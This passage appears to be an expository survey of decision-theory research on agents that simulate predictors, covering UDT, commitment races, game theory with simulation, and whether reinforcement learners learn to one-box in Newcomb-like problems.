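Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of this kind, which they credit to Slepnev. A human plays against a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything.

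The human knows little about UDT except that the agent using it predicts very well. If the human writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, because 1 pays $1 and any higher number pays nothing. So the human writes 9 and gets $9. Writing 10 would be a mistake, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

Without the simulation, it would be hard to say what the players should do. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves where neither player could do better by changing only their own move. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium here, including 5 and 5. Because the agent foresees the human's move, the human can pick whichever equilibrium they like.

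The agent makes the same mistake as in ASP. It computes the human's move and then treats that move as fixed. Soares and Fallenstein call the result "uncomfortable" and compare the human's position to having the first move.

An agent that writes 5 whatever it predicts would do better if the human knew this, because the human's best reply would also be 5. If the human has heard only that UDT predicts well, they will still write 9, and the agent that writes 5 will get nothing instead of $1.

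### A version with two useful moves

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gram_Stone, 2015) reduces the range to the numbers from 0 to 3 and limits the total to 3. Writing 1 counts as cooperating, and writing 2 counts as defecting. Player B predicts perfectly, and player A knows this.

| | B writes 1 | B writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A writes 1 | $1 each | $1 for A, $2 for B |
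| A writes 2 | $2 for A, $1 for B | Nothing for either |

A reasons that B will defect if A cooperates and cooperate if A defects. So A defects and gets $2, while B gets $1. B's predictions don't have to be perfect. If B predicts A's move correctly with probability p, A gets 2p dollars on average by defecting and $1 for certain by cooperating, so A should defect whenever p is above one half.

One reader replied that this is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Here the best response to a defector is to cooperate, as in Chicken, where a driver should swerve if the other won't. The game differs from Chicken, though, because a player who cooperates gets $1 either way, whereas a driver who swerves would prefer the other to swerve too. Another reader thought the game was closer to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide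 some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing.

Readers also disagreed about why the better predictor does worse. One said that stupidity can be an advantage, since a rock resting on the gas pedal beats any intelligent driver at Chicken. Another objected that the rock has nothing to lose, so it makes little sense to say it wins. A third reader attributed the result to predictability, citing Thomas Schelling's point that it often helps to visibly give up some of your options. B can rule out A cooperating, so B has no reason to defect. In another comment, a reader pointed out that the same thing would happen if A showed B a move and left the room before B chose.

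One reader noted that calling B the only predictor is also misleading, because A correctly predicts B's response. Gram_Stone answered that A only infers that response from B's known accuracy and would do badly against an opponent who predicted poorly. Slepnev added that the 2011 model makes this difference between inferring and simulating precise.

Gram_Stone did not think B's choice was unreasonable in itself. If A were a program that always defected, B should cooperate and take the $1, just as the agent beside Nesov's rock should take both boxes. But A defects only because B will cooperate in response. An agent that responds only to the move it foresees treats both kinds of opponent the same way.

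One reader suggested that the UDT agent in the original game could turn itself into a program that always writes 9. This would work against a human who learned of the change before choosing, but if the human had already decided to write 9, both would get nothing.

### When both players choose a policy early

Policy selection works in ASP because the predictor responds to the policy the agent chose early on. A second player may also be trying to choose early. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski argues that UDT has no good way to handle this case.

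A UDT agent has an advantage over an opponent that simply responds to what it learns. The agent can adopt a bullying policy, and the opponent will choose its best response to that policy. The agent has in effect moved first in a logical sense, because the opponent's choice takes account of the agent's policy, whichever of them acts first in time. Two UDT agents cannot both move first in this sense. Each wants to know how the other will respond to its policy, but doesn't want the other's policy to influence its own. Demski compares this to both players writing their decisions on slips of paper without looking, and describes it as a race to make "the most uninformed decision".

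The race also gives the agent a harder decision and less time to make it. In the number game, an agent choosing a number has 11 options, but an agent choosing a policy, which assigns a reply to each number the opponent might write, has 11¹¹, or about 285 billion. The agent has to choose among these policies quickly, and in a way simple enough for the opponent to predict.

Neither player knows which equilibrium the other is aiming for. If both commit to 9, or one commits to 9 and the other to 5, they get nothing. In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they play the game many times, or imagine doing so, and learn from the results. A UDT agent that refuses to learn about its opponent before choosing cannot learn this way. But repeating a game also adds equilibria. According to a group of results called folk theorems, if the players are patient enough, almost any outcome that gives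 each more than it could guarantee for itself can be an equilibrium. Some of these outcomes are much worse for everyone than what they could have had.

Demski suggests that even agents that reason by proof, such as FairBot, resemble players in a repeated game. FairBot corresponds to grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then never cooperates again. Demski offers this as an intuition, not a proof, that reasoning about other players requires learning.

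UDT was supposed to help an agent coordinate with its own copies, and this works because they share a prior. Two separate agents might not share one, so if each disregards everything it has learned, they may be left with quite different beliefs. Demski tentatively suggests that agents could learn from experience which facts to disregard, which might bring their starting beliefs closer together.

A commenter on the post doubted that thinking more could let others exploit an agent. UDT swerves for a madman who will never swerve. But if a clever driver becomes a madman because UDT swerves for madmen, UDT's choice also affects whether the driver becomes one, so UDT could prevent this by being willing to crash.

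The commenter then described an agent that searches for proofs of theorems of the form "if I do a, I get at least u" and takes the action with the highest guaranteed payoff. In Chicken, it swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. Someone asked how a human should play against this agent if it had enough computing power to simulate them, and said they would go straight, expecting the agent to discover this and swerve.

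The commenter agreed, assuming that PA is consistent, since otherwise the human would have to worry that the agent might falsely prove that the human swerves. This assumption lets the human predict the agent better than the agent can predict itself, an advantage that Slepnev's 2011 predictor also had. To avoid swerving, the agent would need some form of logical updatelessness, so that it could prove what the human will do without treating this as fixed when it chooses.

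Slepnev doubted that any theory could identify a best player for multiplayer games, because the best way to play depends on who else is playing. Demski accepted that no strategy succeeds against everyone, but wanted a way to determine the best choice given uncertainty about other players, as ordinary decision theory does for uncertainty about the world.

### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the same danger more generally. Agents that choose only by expected consequences, and don't care how their options came about, are "bullies" because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in. They are also "cowards" because they give in to credible threats. When two such agents play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins, but if both do so before noticing what the other has done, they crash.

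A race can end badly even if both sides want only to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but disagree about which demands count as bullying. One judges demands by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

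Suppose there is $10 to divide and the second party can use at most $5 of it. The Nash rule gives each side $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side two thirds of its maximum, which is $6.67 for the first party and $3.33 for the second. If the first party insists on $6.67 and the second on $5, their demands total $11.67, so they cannot agree.

Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents may foresee this and still commit too soon, because all of them would gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains individually by committing sooner. Costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people, but people find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo mentions a toddler who threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. A program that can rewrite its own code could make such a threat credible. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious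 problem in practice.

Yudkowsky replied that a sensible agent would not reward greedy commitments. Suppose the agent in the number game thinks $5 each is fair. If it foresees a 9, it could write 1 slightly less than five ninths of the time, and otherwise write a number that leaves both with nothing. The human would then get slightly less than $5 on average by writing 9, and could get $5 for certain by writing 5. If the human writes 9 anyway, the agent gets about $0.56 on average instead of the $1 it would get by always writing 1.

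This policy gives the human a reason to write 5 only if the human can foresee it and hasn't already committed to something else. The human could also adopt a similar policy based on a different idea of fairness and punish the agent for insisting on $5. Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory.

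Another approach is to avoid learning of the other side's commitment. In a game of Chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver is blindfolded. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on a similar idea, that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal could stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into a disaster.

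The open-minded approach that Demski defended might undo some rash commitments. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin describe agents that reassess an early commitment when they revise their priors. But this doesn't settle which equilibrium two agents with different priors should choose.

### When does it pay to simulate?

Being able to simulate an opponent is a disadvantage in the number game, but not in every game. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up c units of payoff to learn the other's move. A player who does this then plays the best response to that move.

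In the main example, Alice considers letting a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 with an AI system. If Bobble cooperates, each side gains $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Bobble has too strong a reason to defect, so Alice refuses the deal.

Now let Alice pay $7,000 to test the system and find out what it will do. One equilibrium is still for her to refuse. In another, Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice runs the test five times out of six and trusts Bobble blindly otherwise. Both are then indifferent between their options:

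- Trusting blindly gives Alice an average of 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250. Testing gives her 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, which is also $16,250.
- Cooperating gives Bobble $25,000. Defecting gives it $150,000 one time in six, which is also $25,000 on average.

Both do better than they would without a deal. If the test reduced Alice's payoff by less, she would not use it more often, because Bobble's payoffs would be the same and she would still have to keep it indifferent. Instead, Bobble would defect less often. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides, barring certain ties, as long as it reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

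Simulation can also hurt the player who has it, as in their commitment game. The first number in each cell is the simulator's payoff.

| | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player chooses left, which gives them 1 more than right whatever the simulator does. The simulator responds with down and gets 2. If the other player expects to be simulated, they know the simulator will answer left with down, giving them 1, and right with up, giving them 2. So they choose right, and the simulator gets only 1. This can happen even if simulation is free and optional, because once the other player has chosen right, the simulator gains nothing by declining to simulate.

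The old equilibrium survives when simulation is free, but disappears if someone pays the simulator to simulate. In Chicken, the same subsidy removes the equilibrium in which the simulator goes straight and the other player swerves. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, being able to simulate can never hurt the player who has that ability. For example, if you win by guessing your opponent's number, it helps to be able to compute it.

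Both players can also lose when one can simulate the other. In another example, two people can run a business together that earns each of them 100, and the first person then protects their share with a four-letter password. If the second person could simulate the first's choice of password, they would steal the money. The first person would therefore refuse to start the business, and neither would earn the 100.

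These results assume that simulation reveals the exact move, including the outcome of any random choice. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study a simulator that learns only the probabilities. This protects a randomly chosen password, but it removes the benefit in a simple trust game. Suppose Alice gains 20 if Bob's program cooperates and loses 100 if it defects. If she finds that it cooperates with probability q, trusting it is worth

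20q − 100(1 − q),

which is at least zero when q is 5/6 or more. Bob gains more by defecting, so he lowers q to 5/6. Alice now expects nothing from trusting the program and cannot recover the cost of simulating it, so she refuses the deal. Demski's agent exploited the 95% cutoff in ASP in a similar way.

Alice can do better if she can also trust Bob partially. Suppose partial trust gains her 10 if the program cooperates and loses her 25 if it defects. She now prefers full trust only if q is at least 75/85, or about 88%, and at that level she expects to gain about 5.9. If simulation takes little enough from her payoff, there is again an equilibrium in which both profit. In general, though, it is NP-hard to decide whether simulation will create an equilibrium that improves on all the existing ones, so no known method is fast for every game.

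*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a case in which neither player has an advantage in simulation. Two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma after watching a simulation of themselves playing it, and only the real players' moves affect the payoffs. If there is only one simulation, players who have watched it know that they are real, so they defect. The simulated players therefore watch a simulation too, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that the device doesn't run another.

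As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3. Both players follow grim trigger, so they defect if they have seen any defection in the simulations. A player who has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real, however many simulations it has watched. If it is real, it gains 1 by defecting. In the other 99% of cases it is simulated, and the real players see its defection and defect too, so it gets 1 less. It therefore does better to cooperate.

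Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, so the folk theorems apply. Cooperation is one equilibrium, but a player can also use grim trigger to extort the other, for example by demanding that the other accept being cheated whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by 10. The players still have to settle on one of these equilibria, as in Demski's account of repeated games.

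## Can an agent learn to one-box against a weaker predictor?

Most versions of ASP stipulate that the agent knows how its predictor works. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, argued in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019) that realistic agents have to learn everything they know, so a theory of choice cannot be separated from an account of how the agent came by its beliefs. Learning normally takes many rounds. If Newcomb's problem is repeated, one-boxing earns $1,000,000 each time and two-boxing earns $1,000. Kosoy therefore expected any reinforcement learner, a program that learns from the rewards its actions bring, to end up one-boxing. It would come to believe that taking only the opaque box causes the money to appear there, which is physically false but consistent with everything it has observed.

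### What a simple learner settles on

Finnveden agreed, and thought simple reinforcement learners behave like evidential decision theorists in most situations. But this depends largely on what the predictor can foresee. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners, which estimate the reward of each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. If the predictor foresees each action with some fixed accuracy, Newcomb's problem is an ordinary learning problem, and Kosoy's argument works. Bell and colleagues thought it more realistic that a program can act pseudorandomly, so that the predictor knows only the program's probability p of one-boxing.

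In their version, the opaque box is full with probability p. One-boxing pays 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, and two-boxing pays 5 more in either case. The expected rewards are:

- One-boxing: 10p
- Two-boxing: 10p + 5

A learner that keeps trying both actions will find that two-boxing pays more, whatever p is. Yet a policy that one-boxes with probability p earns an average of

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

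so it is best to one-box every time and earn 10.

Suppose the learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up almost always taking the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if its policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, meaning that no action would yield more than the actions the agent takes, given that it follows that policy. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable, because the box is then sure to be full and two-boxing would yield 15. The only ratifiable policy here is always two-boxing, which yields 5. The simplest logical-induction agent loses ASP for the same reason.

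Their example from outside decision theory is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks better because it causes fewer accidents. But once other drivers know that such cars always drive carefully, they may cut the cars off more often. The daily experiment can't detect this effect, just as an agent can't learn from occasional two-boxing that the predictor leaves the box empty for habitual two-boxers.

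A learner that eventually stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, which is that all the actions it still takes give equal rewards. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so such a learner can settle on one-boxing, but it isn't guaranteed to. Other learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts you will choose, and you survive only if you choose the other. The only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes whichever option currently looks best cannot do this, so it keeps changing its policy.

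These results cover learners that assign values to single actions. Bell and colleagues note that earlier authors usually had the learner assign values to whole policies, and found that it learned to choose the best policy it considered.

### Does the predictor learn too?

Demski asked Kosoy what would happen in a repeated ASP where the predictor is much slower than the agent but also learns. The agent Kosoy had in mind favours whichever of its hypotheses predicts the most reward, and Demski worried that it might never settle on one choice. While two-boxing, it would be drawn to the hypothesis that one-boxing fills the box, but once it switched to one-boxing, it would be drawn to the hypothesis that the box will be full anyway.

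According to Kosoy, the agent learns to one-box if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices. Such a predictor is weak enough for the agent to include a full description of it among its hypotheses, and the agent then finds out that one-boxing for long enough fills the box. But if the predictor only analyses the agent's source code, the agent learns to two-box.

Kosoy doubted that the second kind of predictor makes a fair problem. He had once joked, half seriously, about a predictor with a single line of code that tells it to defect and a comment saying it defects only because it knows you will. If we keep weakening the predictor, we eventually get a program like this, which resembles Nesov's rock. Demski agreed that some predictors must be too weak for the agent to care about, and was willing to judge theories by how they do in the learning versions of ASP instead of the purely logical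 ones.

### Impatience and the last round

Demski raised one difficulty for the learning versions, which is that the rounds may be so far apart that an impatient agent cares more about an extra $1,000 now than about a full box next round. For example, suppose the predictor fills the box if the agent one-boxed in the previous round, and let d be the value to the agent of a dollar next round compared with a dollar now. One-boxing costs $1,000 now and gains $1,000,000 next round, which is worth d × $1,000,000 now, so the agent should one-box if d is greater than 1/1,000. If money loses 1% of its value to the agent with each day of waiting, the agent would one-box if the rounds were a week apart but two-box if they were two years apart.

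Kosoy thought such an agent should two-box, because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later. If it could make a commitment visible to the predictor, it would two-box today and commit to one-boxing next time. Demski saw this as a warning sign, because the agent wants its future self to one-box but will want to two-box when the next round comes. People whose preferences shift this way as a date approaches are often said to discount the future wrongly, and Demski found it plausible that the agent was making the same mistake. But Demski also wanted Kosoy to consider another diagnosis, that the agent can imagine the one-boxing strategy and regret not having followed it.

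Kosoy replied that the one-boxing agent would do worse by its own standards, since the first round counts for more than all the later ones. Demski accepted this for a predictor whose first guess is fixed or random, because then nothing about the agent can affect the first box.

Kosoy was less concerned with impatient agents, because an agent that starts out ignorant needs time to learn and so has to care about the future. An agent that cares mostly about the next thousand years gains little from choosing well a million years from now. Kosoy's claims about what agents learn therefore describe what happens as agents become more and more patient.

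Patience doesn't help in the last round, though. Demski pointed out that an agent that expects no more problems of this kind has no future reward to protect, so it two-boxes. Even a weak predictor can foresee this, and it leaves the box empty. The loss can also spread to earlier rounds. Suppose there are ten rounds and the predictor foresees that the agent will two-box in round 10. The box in round 10 will be empty whatever the agent does in round 9, so the agent has no reason to one-box in round 9 either. The same argument then applies to round 8 and each round before it. A predictor that looks only at the previous choice would not cause this, because one-boxing in round 9 would still lead it to fill the box in round 10.

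### Can the predictor be right the first time?

Demski then described a version in which even an impatient agent has reason to one-box. The agent and the predictor have each other's source code, and both have time to think before the first round. The predictor is a logical inductor, so it can learn about the agent from similar cases in mathematics, without playing any rounds. Its first prediction may therefore be right, even though the agent has far more computing power. An agent that predictably one-boxes would then find a full box in the first round, so an agent that two-boxes loses money from the start.

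Kosoy objected that one cannot assume both that the agent is much stronger than the predictor and that the predictor is likely to be right, because the agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent could do this but has no particular motive to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. Demski's argument seems better for ASP, since the predictor only has to be right about this one agent.

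Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor is right the first time. The agent might learn this by meeting many different predictors in turn. But then it would also learn that one-boxing leads predictors to fill the box, and the problem would again be a repeated one.

Demski proposed that the agent could get this experience by thinking. As with policy selection, even a slow predictor can see a decision that the agent makes early in its deliberation. To find out when an early decision pays, the agent would proceed as follows:

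1. It receives a program that computes its final payoff. The program contains the predictor and the agent itself.
2. It spends the first part of its thinking time on smaller problems of the same general kind, picked at random.
3. It treats each practice problem as a separate game and tries only to maximize the payoff of that game.
4. It notices that in some of these games, agents that decide early do better because others can predict them.
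5. It applies this lesson to the real problem and decides early there too.

An agent that trained like this would not need its designer to tell it how early to choose, a question policy selection leaves open. But the designer would still have to decide how long it practices. Demski conceded that the agent might learn the lesson too late, after it has worked out the forecast, and that it could then probably do no better than two-box.

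### Kosoy's construction

Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and sketched a learning agent that might do something similar. The agent uses incomplete hypotheses, which describe some regularities in its environment and leave the rest open. It judges each hypothesis by the payoff the hypothesis guarantees, whatever happens in the parts left open. If a hypothesis is true and the agent can learn it, a sufficiently patient agent will eventually average at least that payoff per round.

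Kosoy had explained the method earlier in the discussion with the XOR blackmail problem. A blackmailer can predict what you will do and knows whether your house has termites. The blackmailer sends you a letter demanding money if you have termites and won't pay, or if you have none and will pay. Suppose termites strike in 1% of rounds and cost $1,000,000. One true hypothesis is that they strike 1% of the time whatever you do. Under this hypothesis, never paying guarantees an average loss of at most $10,000 per round. Another hypothesis is that you won't have termites if you pay. This fits everything you could observe, since nobody who gets the letter and pays has termites. But it doesn't determine whether the letter will arrive, so in the worst case you never get the chance to pay and you lose $1,000,000 every round. The agent acts on the hypothesis with the better guarantee and refuses to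 pay.

For ASP, Kosoy gives the learner a computer on which it can run any program it likes. Kosoy calls this design Turing reinforcement learning. The game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a predictor that copies the move it expects, so cooperating corresponds to one-boxing. It works like this:

1. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state, including any random bits the agent will use. It already knows the rest of the agent's source code.
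2. The predictor simulates the agent's next move. This succeeds as long as the agent doesn't run any program that is too expensive for the predictor to run.
3. If the simulation fails, the forecast may be wrong. Kosoy suggests that the predictor could then assume that the agent will defect.
4. The predictor cooperates if it expects the agent to cooperate, and otherwise defects.
5. After enough rounds, the agent learns an incomplete hypothesis: if it runs nothing expensive and cooperates, the predictor will cooperate too.
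6. This hypothesis guarantees the payoff for mutual cooperation. If the predictor cannot be exploited, no other policy does better, so the agent learns to cooperate.

With boxes in place of moves, the payoffs are:

| Does the agent run an expensive program? | Agent's choice | Forecast | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | One-boxes | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| No | Two-boxes | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
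| Yes | One-boxes | Two-boxing, by default | $0 |
| Yes | Two-boxes | Two-boxing, by default | $1,000 |

Learning to one-box depends on the predictor leaving the opaque box empty whenever its simulation fails. If the predictor filled the box in those cases, the agent would instead learn to run a program that needs too much computation for the predictor to simulate, take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

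The agent in Slepnev's model simulates the predictor in every case, but Kosoy's agent can learn that using its computing power would leave it worse off. To learn this, it has to consider that running a program may have effects besides producing an answer. Kosoy thought that a realistic agent would need to allow for such effects anyway. The construction also assumes that the predictor can simulate the learner itself, though not the computer attached to it, so it would not help an agent whose ordinary thinking already takes too much computation to simulate.

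So far, nothing in the construction requires the agent to simulate the predictor. Kosoy therefore added a variation in which the agent observes its own state and can learn the exact function that turns this state into a forecast. Slepnev's agent fails when it has this knowledge, because it then treats the forecast as fixed.

Kosoy's agent compares guarantees instead. The function shows what the predictor will do in each state, but does not determine which state the agent will be in. In the worst case, the agent is always in a state that leads the predictor to forecast two-boxing, so the box is empty and the agent can get at most $1,000. The hypothesis from step 5 guarantees $1,000,000, so learning the function as well does not change what the agent does. The function plays the same role here as the belief that paying the blackmailer keeps termites away.

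This also suggests an answer to Demski's worry that the agent would keep switching. If the agent's choice has no effect on the box, the agent is guaranteed only $1,000, because the box might be empty. A hypothesis that the box is always full would guarantee $1,001,000, but the agent would soon refute it by taking both boxes and finding the box empty.

Kosoy did not prove that the construction works. Incomplete hypotheses later became the basis of a theory called infra-Bayesianism. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses it to describe repeated versions of Newcomb's problem (one with opaque boxes, one with transparent boxes, and one with a predictor that sometimes errs), as well as XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result about ratifiable policies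 as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements a small infra-Bayesian agent for problems like Newcomb's.

### Learners with unequal computing power

Research on learners that predict one another often leaves out the inequality in computing power that defines ASP. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents that predict both their own actions and their observations. Each agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, and two copies can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents avoid an endless regress of predictions by consulting an oracle, an imaginary device whose answers take this mutual prediction into account. The proof that their predictions are consistent requires every agent to use the same oracle, so it does not cover an agent with more computing power than the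 others. Meulemans and colleagues leave the case without a shared oracle to future work.

Wyeth (2025) warns in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that what happens as computing power grows without limit may depend on how fast it grows for the agent compared with its environment. Studying agents with unlimited computing power first, and treating real agents as approximations to them, may therefore not work. In ASP the predictor is part of the environment. The agent can always compute the predictor's forecast before choosing if its own power grows much faster than the predictor's, but never if the predictor's power grows fast enough to stay ahead.
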